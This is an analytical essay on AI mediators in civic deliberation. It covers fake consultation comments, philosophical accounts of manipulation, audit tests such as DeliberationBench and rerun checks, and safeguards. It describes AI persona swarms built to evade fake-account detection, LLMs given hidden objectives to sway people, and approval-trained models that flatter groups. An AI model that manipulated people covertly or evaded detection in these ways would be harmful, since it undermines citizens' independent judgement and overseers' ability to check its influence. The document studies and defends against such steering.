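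The board rejected the proposal by seven votes to five, so two members could have reversed the decision by switching sides. Nobody has shown that the comments changed any member's vote. Planning Magazine is more cautious than the Times about the software's role, writing that an AI platform "may have helped generate" the emails. The records establish that the comments came through the platform, but not how much of the text an AI system wrote.

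Paid letter campaigns are much older than LLMs. In 2021 New York's attorney general reported that nearly 18 million of the more than 22 million comments in a 2017 federal consultation on internet regulation were fake. A campaign funded by broadband companies accounted for about 8.5 million of them, many from contractors who invented people's consent. A college student on the other side used software to submit more than seven million under made-up names.

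Large numbers of letters were therefore possible without AI, but LLMs make it easy to word each one differently. An official who receives ten thousand copies of one letter can recognise a campaign and count it as one argument with many signatures. If the letters are all worded differently, they look like the work of ten thousand people who each thought about the matter, and a summarising tool that groups comments by theme would probably report them that way. LLMs don't produce this variety automatically, though, as AI delegates showed when they wrote similar opinions on Habermolt.

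### Forecasts of coordinated AI personas

In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2026) expect a single operator to be able to run thousands of AI personas that join communities, answer people in character and stay for months. The personas would share an aim but vary their style, and would test different messages and spread the ones that worked. Software that looks for fake accounts usually searches for suspiciously similar behaviour, so personas that vary enough could escape it.

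The main harm they foresee is "synthetic consensus", in which people change their views because everyone around them seems to agree. The false agreement can mislead even if every individual claim is open to dispute. It also damages a group's ability to learn from its members, which depends on each member judging independently.

Suppose repairing the lift would really cost £4,000, and forty residents each estimate the price. A typical estimate is wrong by £2,000, but the errors are independent and as likely to be high as low, so they mostly cancel out. The average of all forty is typically wrong by only about £320 ($2{,}000/\sqrt{40}$). Then twenty fake residents all say £10,000. The average rises by £2,000, and more fake estimates would push it further from the true cost. Readers who see twenty people agree on £10,000 will take that as strong evidence, even though the figure came from one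 person.

Schroeder and colleagues present such swarms as imminent rather than established. In the more modest cases that have been documented, deepfakes appeared in the 2024 election campaigns in Taiwan and India, and fabricated news outlets tried to influence debates on subjects such as climate policy. The University of Zurich's experiment on Reddit did not test whether AI personas could coordinate to fake a consensus.

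The closest human precedent is the 2016 campaign in which Russia's Internet Research Agency paid people to pose as Americans on Twitter. Schroeder and colleagues cite studies that found that 1% of users saw 70% of its content, and that found no measurable effect on opinions or turnout. They attribute these results to the limits of human labour, which LLMs remove. That is plausible for the volume of posts, but more posts may not reach anyone outside the same 1%. Personas that could hold a conversation and win followers might do better, but nobody has yet measured this in the field.

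Fake participants have an easier task in a consultation than on a social network. They don't need followers or have to persuade the public, because the council running the consultation has promised to read, or at least count, every response. Open online consultations are the most exposed, because a fake participant is as easy to add as a real one. A citizens' assembly that chooses its members by lot and meets in person is much harder to infiltrate.

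## Where the comparison with human manipulators fails

The chair of the residents' meeting wanted a new lift, and each of her tricks served that aim. AI systems often steer deliberation without any such aim. In the charity study, groups with an AI facilitator gave a women's fund up to 5.5 percentage points less than groups without one, although the facilitator's instructions favoured no charity.

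Suppose a town's residents use an AI facilitator to divide £100,000 of the council's budget among local causes. The facilitator repeats figures that residents mention, the group settles near some of the lower ones, and a women's refuge gets £5,500 less than it would have without the facilitator. Nobody at the council or the company that trained the model wanted this, and nobody has noticed. Philosophers would disagree about whether this is manipulation, mainly because they disagree about what a manipulator must intend.

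### Four accounts of one unwanted shift

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, define manipulation as hidden influence that is intentional and exploits a weakness in how someone makes decisions. An influence is hidden if people are unaware of it and could not easily discover it by examining what was affecting their choice. Anchoring is one of the weaknesses they list, and the shift in the refuge's share is hidden. A resident could reread every message in the chat without learning that groups like hers give the refuge less when the facilitator is present. Only the intention is missing, so on this account nobody manipulated her.

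Robert Noggle defined manipulation in 1996, in a passage the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, as the attempt to make someone's beliefs, emotions or attention fall short of certain ideals. A belief falls short if it is false, an emotion if it does not suit the situation, and attention if it dwells on something less relevant to the choice. Werner (2024), in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, calls this account influencer-centred. A group that dwells on a figure somebody typed in passing falls short, but nobody tried to make that happen. On Noggle's account, the residents' reasoning could therefore go wrong just as it would under a skilled manipulator, even though nobody manipulated them.

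The philosopher Klenk, in *(Online) Manipulation*, denies that manipulation has to be hidden. He borrows the example of a father who doesn't want his daughter to visit New York and keeps telling her that her parents will be sick with fear. She may see what he is doing and still cancel the trip out of guilt. Klenk defines a manipulator as someone who aims to get another person to do, think or feel something by a certain method, and disregards whether that method reveals any reasons for it. He first called this attitude "carelessness" but now prefers "indifference" because, as he explains in *Rethinking Manipulation*, the older word suggested laziness, and many manipulators plan carefully.

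The refuge's case is harder to judge. The council aimed to get the residents to agree, and the cut to the refuge's share was a side effect that nobody aimed for. On Klenk's account, the council manipulated the residents into agreeing if it chose a facilitator that produces agreement by repeating figures and didn't care whether a repeated figure gave anyone a reason to accept it. A facilitator that mostly asks members for their reasons looks better by this standard, but in the charity study the larger shift occurred with the facilitator that asked questions.

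Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, wrote specifically about systems whose designers did not want them to manipulate anyone. Instead of a single definition, they propose four things to examine:

- **Incentive:** whether influencing people in this way would have earned the system a better score in training.
- **Intent:** whether the system can be understood as reasoning or planning about how the behaviour serves an objective.
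- **Covertness:** how far people are unaware of the way the system is trying to change them.
- **Harm:** whether people end up worse off than they would have been otherwise.

The refuge's case is strong on covertness but weak on incentive and intent. Developers often train models on people's approval, which might reward repeating a member's own suggestion, but it is hard to see how training would have rewarded a smaller grant for a refuge. I also see no sign that the facilitator planned the result. Harm is disputable because the money went to other good causes and nobody can say what the correct division was. Carroll and colleagues warn that any judgement of harm depends on values, including the choice of what to compare the outcome with.

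The verdicts depend partly on what the council knew, as three versions of the case show.

| Account | Nobody wanted the shift or knew of it | The council knew and did nothing | The council secretly ordered it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Susser and colleagues | No | Doubtful | Yes |
| Noggle (1996) | No | Doubtful | Yes |
| Klenk | Only if getting agreement is the relevant aim | The same, but indifference is easier to show | Yes |
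| Carroll and colleagues | Probably not | Probably not | Probably, if the shift is harmful |

The doubtful entries depend on whether someone who foresees a result and lets it happen also intends it. The entries for Carroll and colleagues are the same in the first two versions because their questions are about the system, and the facilitator behaves the same way whether or not the council has read a report about it.

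### Whether a machine can intend or lie

Carroll and colleagues say they use "intent" without making any claim about a machine's mind or moral status. This makes it possible to look for intent in behaviour. Under one set of criteria they discuss, which their co-author Henry Ashton drew from criminal law, a system intends a result if it could have acted differently, can observe whether the result occurs, foresees that its action will cause the result, and benefits from it.

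The facilitator in the town could have written other messages and could see the figures people proposed. But there is no evidence that it foresaw a smaller share for the refuge, and the result did not serve any goal it had. Gemini fits the criteria much better in the experiments where researchers gave it a hidden goal of promoting one option. It could follow the participant's replies, and its task was to win the participant over. So a machine can intend something in this limited sense, and an AI advocate is more likely to do so than an AI mediator.

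Another test Carroll and colleagues describe is to change the effect of an action and see whether the system changes its behaviour. An experimenter could arrange for groups to ignore repeated figures. If the facilitator then switched to belittling the refuge's work and the refuge's share fell again, that would suggest the facilitator was pursuing the lower share. If it kept repeating figures to no effect, the original shift was probably incidental.

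There is no agreed way to measure intent. Several definitions require knowing what a system predicts and values, which developers cannot directly observe in a language model. A model may also process information in terms that don't correspond to human concepts, so a plan to influence people might not be recognisable as one.

The conditions for lying are stricter still. Under the common definition that Carroll and colleagues report, deceiving someone means intending them to believe something you think is false. A chatbot that invents a price because it has none to report does not meet this definition. But suppose a model estimates the cost of repairing a building's lift at £4,000 whenever someone asks it neutrally, and at £20,000 whenever its instructions tell it to argue for a new lift. Ignorance does not explain the second figure. Whether or not "lie" is the right word, the residents have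 good reason to treat that figure as they would treat a lie, and to ask who wrote the instructions.

### Keeping the word for agents

Much talk of manipulative machines may be imprecise. Cardiff University's *Can Machines Manipulate Us?* (2024) considers the view that people who complain about manipulative algorithms really mean the designers, engineers or companies behind them. This view has a good deal in its favour, because calling someone a manipulator is an accusation, and an accusation makes sense only against someone who can answer it, apologise or stop. A council that blames "the algorithm" for the refuge's loss diverts attention from its own choice of supplier.

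Without a requirement of intent, the word "manipulation" would also cover too much. Carroll and colleagues describe a system that tries random actions during training and happens on one that is covert and harmful. They consider a definition that counts this as manipulation too lax. A stuffy meeting room can make people settle quickly on the first figure they hear, but nobody would say that the room manipulated them. In *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023) also value intent because it separates purposeful from incidental manipulation.

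People seem able to manipulate others without much of a plan. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Marcia Baron's view that it is enough to want someone to do something and to be reckless about how one gets them to do it, even without being aware of this. In Kate Manne's example, Joan gives extravagant gifts to relatives she thinks neglect her, and the gifts make them feel guilty, though she doesn't consciously intend this. Young children can be manipulative too. If the standard for people is this low, a machine's lack of conscious intention does not settle whether it can manipulate.

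We can also distinguish an algorithm from a stuffy room without assuming that the algorithm has a mind. In *Types of Social Influence and Manipulation Without Intention*, a post on Cardiff University's blog (2024), Klenk proposes counting an influence as non-accidental if it follows from what the system optimises for. YouTube's recommender system meets this test when it keeps people on the site, because it optimises for the time they spend there. A stuffy meeting room doesn't, because nobody chose it to end discussions. An app that tests a hundred notifications and keeps whichever brings people back has been shaped by its effects on them, even if its designers never looked at the winning notification.

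This reply is convincing for systems that developers optimise for their effect on people. It applies to the Habermas Machine in one respect, because its reward model selects statements by how strongly people are likely to endorse them. A statement could score well because it gives good reasons or because it is soothingly vague. The reply does not apply to the refuge's £5,500, since no one has shown that any training process favoured that result.

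Klenk's definition is also very broad. It covers parents who distract a small child instead of explaining, and he thinks manipulation in this sense is often permissible. Finding that a mediator manipulates people would therefore do little to settle whether a council should stop using it. Anne Barnhill, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, suggests identifying the feature of an influence that people object to and asking whether influence with that feature is a problem. In the refuge case, that feature is a change in the budget that no resident could give a reason for. The objection stands even if we reserve the word "manipulation" for agents and say that the facilitator merely steered the group.

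### An influence hidden from everyone

Human manipulators usually know what they are hiding. The chair knew that the other two quotations did not exist, and a neighbour who questioned her closely might have got her to admit it. Questioning the town's facilitator or its operators could not have revealed the shift in the same way, because none of them had noticed it.

Warning people about an AI system may not prevent manipulation. Carroll and colleagues hold that someone who knows of an influence and genuinely accepts it has been persuaded, not manipulated. But they find it unclear what people would need to know about an AI system: that it is running, how its developers trained it, or how it chooses each message. A notice saying "an AI facilitates this discussion" covers only the first. Even a specific warning may not be enough, since Timothy Wilson and colleagues found in 1996 that telling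 people about anchoring did not prevent it.

Klenk also objects to defining manipulation as hidden influence because of where it can place the blame. If an influence stops being manipulation once people uncover it, they can seem at fault for failing to do so. Governments may also find it easier to educate the public than to restrain those influencing it. With an AI mediator, the council would be teaching forty residents about anchoring when it could have changed one instruction.

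### Responsibility without a manipulator

*Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) lists several ways to address an AI system's apparent lack of intention. One can look for intention in the designers, the purpose of the product or the user. One can also ask whether the harm was foreseeable, regardless of intention, as courts do in negligence cases.

In the refuge case, no one intended to manipulate. The designers wanted a useful facilitator, the product was meant to help groups agree, and the council wanted a fair division. Foreseeability is a more promising test, though what is foreseeable changes over time. The first town to use such a facilitator could hardly have predicted the shift, but a town that bought the same system after researchers had published a similar result could have asked the supplier whether it had tested for this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a related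 option, which is to call an algorithm manipulative when its designer took too little care to prevent manipulative influence. Under that standard, a designer can be at fault even if no one wanted the outcome.

Financial regulators have faced the same choice about intent. Carroll and colleagues report that market manipulation legally requires intent in the United States but not in the United Kingdom. They add that removing this requirement is not straightforward, particularly in criminal law. The difficulty is smaller for a council because it mostly needs to decide whether a result can stand and who should pay for putting it right, and neither decision requires proof that someone is a manipulator.

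Sometimes nobody will have been negligent either. If the first town took reasonable care, there may be no one to blame for the refuge's £5,500, but the town can still hold the discussion again. When a faulty counting machine misreads ballots, officials recount them without first finding someone to blame, and a town could likewise reconsider a budget that depended on an unnoticed quirk of a language model. If the supplier was careless, it should pay for the second meeting, but the residents have a claim to that meeting either way.

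### No stake in the outcome and no name to lose

The chair may have acted partly to help her cousin sell a lift. A language model has no relatives to help, does not live in the block and will not pay a share of the bill, so it lacks the most common reason for bias in people who run meetings, a personal stake in the decision.

The companies and public bodies behind an AI system do have interests. Palomo Hernández suggests that Google could benefit from developing the Habermas Machine because a mediator seen to reduce conflict would make AI in general seem less risky, and people might then demand less regulation. He has no evidence that this incentive influenced the design. The incentive would also be to make the machine popular with all sides rather than to favour one.

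Training can give an AI system something a little like a stake in the outcome. Carroll and colleagues point out that training a model on human approval gives it an incentive to win approval by any available means. They mention that chatbots may sound authoritative even when wrong because confident language led the people rating their answers to approve of them. A mediator trained this way might tend to tell a group that its members agree, because groups like to hear it. Human mediators can have the same incentive, as those who earned bonuses in the Habermas Machine experiments did.

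Mackie's safeguard, concern for reputation, is weaker for an AI mediator than for a professional facilitator, who risks losing future work if she pushes groups towards her own view. A supplier that serves a hundred councils has even more to lose from a scandal, but only if someone notices the bias. Residents who would hear a facilitator's partisan remarks and complain about her can't notice a shift of 5.5 points in an average, so the supplier may have little to fear.

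### Whether people trust a machine to be neutral

A biased mediator does more damage if participants think it has no bias. Palomo Hernández reports that the Habermas Machine's developers claimed it could "overcome the potential for mediator bias", but objects that there is no agreed definition of bias. In a narrow sense, bias is inaccuracy, while in a wider sense it is any socially undesirable tendency. If most of a town's comments come from its richest district, a summary that reproduces the balance of comments exactly is unbiased in the narrow sense but biased in the wider one. Participants told that a mediator is unbiased may not know which sense the speaker means.

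There is some evidence that people give more weight to advice from machines than from other people. Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore found in 2019 that people revising a numerical estimate generally moved further towards the same advice when they thought it came from an algorithm instead of a person. In the experiment on slanted search summaries, participants who trusted AI more also moved further on several measures. This is only a correlation, and those participants may be easier to sway by other means too.

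Other evidence suggests the opposite. Andreas Jungherr and Adrian Rauchfleisch (2025) described deliberation to a representative sample of 1,850 Germans, telling some that AI would carry out tasks such as moderation and others that people would. Those who read about AI were less willing to take part and expected lower-quality deliberation. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey found in 2015 that people who had watched an algorithm make mistakes often preferred a human forecaster, even when the algorithm had done better. Americans also divided along party lines over fact-checks labelled as Grok's, but not over those labelled as Perplexity's.

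Whether people trust a machine as neutral seems to depend on the task, who owns the system and whether they have seen it fail. Logg and colleagues' tasks were mostly estimates, which people may think suit a computer better than disputes about values do. An AI mediator also seldom makes the kind of visible mistake that put off participants in the 2015 experiments, because residents rarely learn what a summary has left out.

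If the reluctance that Jungherr and Rauchfleisch found keeps people who distrust AI out of discussions that use it, the remaining participants will be more trusting than the public and less inclined to question a summary. None of these studies gave people the same slanted summary labelled as the work of either an AI system or a human secretary, which is the comparison that matters most for a council.

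### One bias in a hundred towns

Suppose a hundred towns each divide £100,000 with the help of a facilitator, and each facilitator has some bias that raises or lowers the share given to women's refuges. Across all the facilitators the towns might have used, the bias averages zero and has a standard deviation of $\sigma = 5$ percentage points. The error in the towns' combined spending on refuges depends on how closely the facilitators' biases are correlated.

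If $\rho$ is the correlation between the biases of any two towns, the variance of the average over $n$ towns has two parts. Each town contributes its own variance, $\sigma^2$, and each of the $n(n-1)$ ordered pairs of towns contributes $\rho\sigma^2$. Dividing the total by $n^2$ and taking the square root gives the spread of the average bias:

$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{1}{n} + \rho\,\frac{n-1}{n}}$$

The table shows the result for a hundred towns. The figures are purely illustrative, since nobody has measured $\rho$ for human or AI facilitators.

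| How the biases are related | Spread of the average bias | Typical error in the combined £10 million |
|---|---|---|
| Independent ($\rho = 0$) | 0.5 points | £50,000 |
| Partly shared ($\rho = 0.25$) | about 2.5 points | about £250,000 |
| Identical ($\rho = 1$) | 5 points | £500,000 |

Even a modest correlation between facilitators' biases removes most of the benefit of having many facilitators. At $\rho = 0.25$, averaging over a hundred towns reduces bias only about as much as averaging over four independent ones. Adding more towns hardly helps, because the spread of the average can never fall below $\sigma\sqrt{\rho}$, which is 2.5 points here. If the biases were independent, ten thousand towns would reduce the spread to 0.05 points.

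Towns that use one model with the same instructions probably share much more of their bias than towns that each use a human facilitator. Human facilitators are not fully independent either, since many learned their methods on similar courses and come from similar backgrounds. Buying from different suppliers may help less than expected, because different models can have similar faults. Zhu and colleagues, for example, found that all 18 of their summarisers neglected unusual opinions.

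A single town's refuge can expect an error of about five points whether or not other towns have the same one. The correlation does harm at the national level, where a charity working in all hundred towns might lose money in nearly every one, and officials might take the agreement between towns as a sign of what the public wants.

One advantage of a shared bias is that it is easier to find and correct. The charity study could detect a shift because many groups had the same facilitator. If each group had had a different person with a different bias, the effects would have cancelled out in the average. Once someone finds a fault in a shared model, a single change can correct it in every town, whereas biased people would have to be corrected one by one.

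### What a machine makes easier

An organiser can give an AI system the same forty emails again and compare the summaries. If the model starts afresh each time, the differences show how much was left to chance. This check would be impossible with a human secretary, who would remember the first version of the minutes and might defend it. The system's instructions are also in writing, so a council can publish them. A human chair could publish her instructions from the council, but not her private reasons for calling on one neighbour before another.

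A model does not get tired or bear grudges. If a participant quarrelled with the chair last winter, the chair may be slower to let her speak, while a model with no record of the quarrel would not be influenced by it. This is an improvement for people whom a local organiser dislikes, but a model can still treat them unequally for reasons other than fatigue or resentment. A summariser can neglect the middle of a long debate, and an abuse filter can flag one group's way of speaking more often than another's. A deployer can also give a system a memory of earlier meetings, which would bring back some of the problem with grudges.

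### Which differences change the danger

Some of these differences lessen the danger. The mediator has no stake in the lift and no quarrel with Mrs Okafor, so it lacks two common motives for cheating her, and organisers can inspect its work more thoroughly than a person's. Other differences increase the danger, because the mediator has no reputation of its own to protect, its influence may be unknown even to the people who run it, and its faults can recur wherever councils use the same model. Misplaced trust in its neutrality probably adds to the danger too, though the evidence is mixed and the effect may be confined to people who already trust AI.

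The absence of intention belongs to neither group. It changes whom the residents can blame, and perhaps what they should call what happened to them, but the refuge loses £5,500 either way. The same is true of whether a machine can lie. An unintended shift may be harder to stop, because there is no one to shame or dismiss.

Repeated runs and published instructions protect the residents only if someone compares the runs and reads the instructions. But a council takes on the shared bias as soon as it uses the same model as everyone else.

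## Detecting and limiting steering

An auditor who reruns an AI mediator, or compares meetings with and without one, will nearly always find some difference. Since deliberation is supposed to change minds, the auditor first needs a standard for which kinds of influence are acceptable.

### A standard borrowed from deliberative polls

People rarely agree on which opinions a discussion should produce, but they may agree on a fair way to hold one. An auditor can then check whether an AI system moves people's opinions in the same direction as that process. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) uses the deliberative poll as the fair process, because participants in these polls read balanced briefing material, talk to people who disagree with them and question competing experts.

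*DeliberationBench* used the results of four American polls held between 2019 and 2023, with 2,460 participants in all, and selected 65 proposals on subjects such as taxes, voting rules, energy and the design of chatbots. Another 4,088 Americans, recruited online, were each randomly assigned a topic and one of six LLMs, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4. Three-quarters discussed the topic with the LLM, for about ten minutes on average, while the rest chatted with it about travel. The LLMs were not told to persuade anyone, and according to the paper's supplement, their only instruction in the policy discussions was not to reveal the model's name or company. Participants rated the proposals from 0 to 10 before and after the conversation.

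For each proposal, Hewitt and colleagues compared the average change after talking to an LLM with the average change in the original poll. The two were positively correlated, both for the questions on American policy (p = 0.02) and for those on chatbots (p = 0.01). These correlations are unlikely to be due to chance, but the p-values don't measure how strong they are. There was no significant correlation among the people who had talked about travel, but that group was a third of the size of the other, so its averages were noisier and a correlation would have been harder to detect.

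The average gap between Democrats and Republicans narrowed by 0.31 points in the polls but hardly changed after the conversations with LLMs. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that LLMs may tell people what they want to hear more often than a fellow citizen with opposing views would, but did not test this. Failing to bring people closer together is weak evidence of bad influence. *Beyond Polarization* (2026), a study of two large online deliberative polls covering 32 countries, found that participants' opinions converged on some issues and spread out on others.

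### The right direction by the wrong route

Suppose well-informed residents tend to move towards repairing the lift. A chatbot might move other residents the same way by explaining what a repair would cost, or by inventing a story about a new lift plunging down its shaft. The benchmark would score both equally well. Kroner Dale, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt, in *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?*, accept that a model could push people in the right direction with faulty arguments or by giving only one side. They recommend using the benchmark alongside tests of whether a model improves people's factual beliefs and represents opposing views fairly. They would treat a correlation of zero or below as a warning, but they don't want developers to train models to raise it.

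A correlation also does not detect some faults. It stays the same if every shift triples, so a model that moved people three times as far as deliberation did would score just as well. It also stays the same if a model pushes people an extra half-point towards every proposal. With dozens of proposals, a model could be badly biased on one without lowering the correlation much. Hewitt and colleagues therefore advise examining any large divergence individually, especially if it benefits the company that made the model.

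The polls are open to dispute because someone has to choose the briefing material, and an LLM might diverge from a poll because it gave people better information. For most councils, though, the main difficulty is that nobody has held a deliberative poll on their question, and the experiment tested private conversations with a chatbot, whereas a mediator works with a group. So a council needs tests that compare its own mediator's behaviour under different conditions.

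### Rerunning a summariser

The cheapest test needs no participants. An auditor runs the summariser twenty times on the forty residents' emails, using the council's instructions and changing nothing between runs. LLMs usually vary their answers a little, so this shows how much variation to expect by chance. The auditor then does another twenty runs, shuffling the emails before each one. If supporters of the repair get between 18% and 24% of the summary in the first set of runs, but between 10% and 35% in the second, the order of the emails matters and whoever arranges them has some control over the result.

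An auditor can test a summariser for partisanship by swapping the sides. The auditor prepares one batch with 22 emails for the repair and 12 for a new lift, and another with the numbers reversed. An even-handed summariser should give the larger side about the same space in both. If the repair gets 40% of the summary when it has the majority, but the new lift gets 75% when it has the majority, the summariser favours either the new lift or the way its supporters write. Matching the emails for length and detail helps to distinguish the two. With party-political material, the auditor can keep the arguments the same and swap the party names.

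Both tests compare runs, so they can't detect an omission that happens every time. A summariser that always dropped Mrs Okafor's repair would seem stable. To catch this, the auditor can plant a new proposal in one email, then in two, five and ten, and record how often the summary mentions it. If the proposal never appears until ten residents have suggested it, the council knows that the summariser leaves out ideas with less support than that.

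### How many groups a test needs

An auditor has to test a facilitator in real discussions, because a facilitator responds to what people say. The auditor randomly chooses which groups get the facilitator and keeps the question, the time and the background material the same for all of them. Having each group hold discussions both with and without the facilitator, in random order, is more efficient because the auditor can then compare each group with itself. The auditor counts each group as one observation, whatever its size, because its members influence one another.

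Parisi and colleagues used a standard formula to decide how many groups their charity study needed:

$$G = \left(\frac{z_1 + z_2}{d}\right)^2$$

Here $d$ is the smallest effect worth detecting. It equals the average difference between a group's results with and without the facilitator, divided by the standard deviation of those differences. The value of $z_1$ depends on how strong the evidence has to be before the researchers call a difference real. They planned two main comparisons, so they split the usual 5% threshold and allowed each a 2.5% risk of a false alarm. Since a difference could go either way, that leaves 1.25% in each tail of the bell curve, which gives $z_1 = 2.241$. The value of $z_2$ depends on the power, which is the chance of detecting the effect if it exists. For 80% power, $z_2 = 0.842$. They wanted to detect an effect of $d = 0.19$, so

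$$G = \left(\frac{2.241 + 0.842}{0.19}\right)^2 \approx 263.3$$

which rounds up to 264 groups, or 792 people in groups of three. Parisi and colleagues recruited 796 people, but dropouts left them with 225 complete groups. That reduced the power for an effect of this size to about 73%.

Because $d$ is squared, halving the effect roughly quadruples the number of groups. The table uses the same threshold and power.

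| Effect to detect ($d$) | Groups needed |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 39 |
| 0.19 | 264 |
| 0.1 | 951 |

A citizens' assembly with ten tables could reliably detect only effects of about one standard deviation or larger. It would miss an effect of 0.19 standard deviations about 95% of the time, so a council that found no significant difference in its own assembly would learn almost nothing about small effects.

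Detecting steering towards a particular option takes even more groups, because nobody knows beforehand which option will gain or lose. Allowing for all 18 comparisons in the charity study would have raised the number needed to just over 400 groups, even if the researchers could have compared each group with itself. They could not do that for individual charities, because each group discussed each charity only once.

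Twenty-seven assemblies with ten tables each could provide enough groups for the simpler test if they all used the same facilitator and every table also held a discussion without it. But a supplier is in a better position to run one large test and share the results with every buyer.

### Separate measures for decisions, participation and satisfaction

Parisi and colleagues recommend that evaluations separately measure whether groups agree, what they decide, how they take part and how they feel about the process. Their facilitators shifted money between charities without measurably changing overall agreement, and a single "quality" score could have hidden this. For example, an auditor of a council's budget meeting would record the share each cause received, who spoke and whose proposals the group took up before looking at the feedback forms.

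Satisfaction is the easiest of these to collect and the least useful to an auditor looking for steering. In the charity study, people who said they cared more about the outcome were less likely to prefer having no facilitator (a correlation of −0.32). A council that relied on its most committed participants to complain might therefore hear few complaints. Participants in Hewitt and colleagues' study rated some LLMs as clearly more accurate and enjoyable than others, but the models did not differ significantly overall in how they moved participants' opinions.

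Liu and colleagues make ratings somewhat more informative by asking participants before the discussion what rating they expect to give an AI facilitator, then subtracting this from their later rating. If someone expects to give a 4 out of 5 and then does, the adjusted rating is zero. This helps remove the effect of people's general enthusiasm for or dislike of AI, but the result still only measures how the facilitator came across.

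### Tracing a summary back to its sources

Tests like these show what a mediator tends to do, but participants also need protection during their own discussion. Researchers have run experiments on warnings, and a large platform already uses human approval for some decisions. Most of the other safeguards below are still proposals.

*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (Zaghouani, 2026) proposes linking every clause of a summary to the contributions it draws on. Software would split the summary into clauses and score how closely each clause matches each contribution. It would then remove the likely sources and regenerate the clause to see whether it changes. A participant might see a clause labelled "likely influenced by contributions 47 and 92", with a confidence score.

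The removal step matters because similar wording does not prove influence. A model might write that repairs are cheaper than replacements even if nobody had said so. But if ten residents made the same point, removing any one of their emails would change nothing, and the software might report that none of the ten had any influence. It would need to remove all ten together, and to repeat each run because an LLM's wording varies even when the input is the same.

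A reader could use the links to trace a clause to its source, and Mrs Okafor could use them to see what her email had influenced. The second is better for detecting omissions, because if her email had influenced nothing, she would know that the summary had left it out.

Zaghouani also suggests a warning whenever nothing in the summary has a similarity score of at least 0.7 with a cluster of similar comments, though he says pilot studies should adjust this figure. Relying on such a threshold alone would be risky. In the toy debate about doughnuts, a summary that swapped two people's opinions scored 0.72 on a comparable measure, so reversing a view might not trigger the warning.

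Nobody has yet tested whether such links help participants find errors. Zaghouani presents the system as a blueprint and describes the experiments that would test it.

### A right to contest

Finding an error helps only if someone has to respond to it. Weinberg wants organisers to show people how software categorised their comments and let them flag mistakes, and he reports that publicly sponsored consultations still largely fail to do this. Zaghouani's version would let each participant challenge $3 + 2(1-p)$ clauses per round, where $p$ is their cluster's share of the participants, so people in smaller clusters would get more challenges. The six residents who would rather wait, 15% of the forty, would get 4.7 each, and the 22 supporters of the repair would get 3.9. A difference of less than one challenge per person seems unlikely to protect a minority much, especially as the majority has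 more people making challenges.

The final text would also need explicit human approval, with a right of veto, which participants in the Habermas Machine experiments did not have.

Those experiments suggest that participants' critiques can improve a draft, but few Habermolt users corrected what their agents had written. A right to contest a summary may mostly help people who have the time and confidence to check it, so instead of waiting for complaints, organisers could ask a random sample of contributors whether the summary represents them.

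### Human approval on Stanford's platform

The Stanford Online Deliberation Platform has hosted more than 30,000 people since 2018 in video discussions, typically with 8 to 15 participants each. *Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation* (Gelauff, Goel and Sakshuwong, 2026) describes how the platform divides moderation between software and people. Software manages a visible queue of speakers, but no AI character runs the meeting. Participants vote on when to move to the next topic, within time limits. If software flags a comment as toxic, it polls the other participants and passes the result to a human supervisor, who decides what to do.

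Gelauff and colleagues require a human in the loop for most AI interventions in live discussions, but some prompts go out automatically. Someone who has been silent for about three minutes may get a private message encouraging them to speak, and some of these messages include the argument that the group has discussed least. The organisers vet the list of arguments in advance, so the AI cannot invent one. But the organisers still control what is on the list, and the software selects which argument each person sees.

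The platform randomly skips some of these prompts so that its developers can estimate how well they work. Developers could use the same method to detect steering with little extra effort. If people's final opinions moved further towards an argument when the software sent a prompt than when it skipped it, the prompt would have shifted opinion in that direction. Large platforms could run this kind of experiment continuously on most routine interventions.

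Gelauff and colleagues present human oversight as a design principle and have not tested its effect on steering. The closest evidence is a Finnish experiment that randomly assigned people to meet in person with a human moderator, by ordinary video call with a human moderator, or on the platform without one. Opinions shifted similarly in all three formats. This result is reassuring about a fairly restrained form of automation, but only 266 people in 28 rooms used the platform, so the experiment could have missed a small difference.

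Human approval also works better against some faults than others. A supervisor can stop a moderator from deleting a legitimate comment or announcing a false consensus. But a supervisor would probably have approved all the messages that lost the women's refuge £5,500, because each one looked harmless on its own.

### Several independent mediators

A council could give the same emails to several AI summarisers and publish every summary, or investigate wherever the summaries disagree. If each of three summarisers had a 30% chance of missing a particular point in the emails and their errors were independent, all three would miss it 2.7% of the time, but if they always missed it in the same cases, the figure would be 30%.

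Models share weaknesses, as Zhu and colleagues' summarisers did. Hewitt and colleagues also found that six LLMs from different companies moved people's views in very similar ways. A second LLM may still catch random errors and biases specific to one company's models, but a human summariser would probably add more independence than a fourth LLM.

Having the models discuss their drafts with each other may not help either. Zaghouani cites a test in which choosing the best of several LLM answers worked far better than having LLMs deliberate, at lower cost. That test did not cover political bias, and no experiment seems to have measured whether using several mediators reduces steering in a human group.

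### Warning people during the conversation

Two experiments from 2026 tested software that monitors a chatbot and warns the user about manipulation. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026), 488 people sought advice from an LLM that had a harmful hidden objective. Some of them saw warnings that named the LLM's tactics, highlighted the words that used those tactics and explained the hidden incentives. Their beliefs shifted 78% less towards the LLM's objective than those of people who saw no warnings.

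The effect is large, but every participant talked to a manipulative LLM, so the experiment cannot show whether people would also reject honest advice that the software wrongly flagged. Such rejections would matter a great deal in a political debate.

Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues (2026), in *AI Watchdog*, got weaker results. Their 150 participants planned a trip and did research for a work presentation with a chatbot whose script included tactics such as flattery and favouring certain brands. One group received no warnings. The others received an explanation of the tactics beforehand or a warning when a tactic occurred, with or without having to write a response.

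Only the immediate warning that required no response significantly reduced how often people followed the chatbot's manipulative recommendations, from 71.7% to 53.7%. When people had to respond to the warning, the rate was 63.0%, which did not differ significantly from either figure. With about thirty people in each group, the experiment was too small to establish that requiring a response made the warning less effective.

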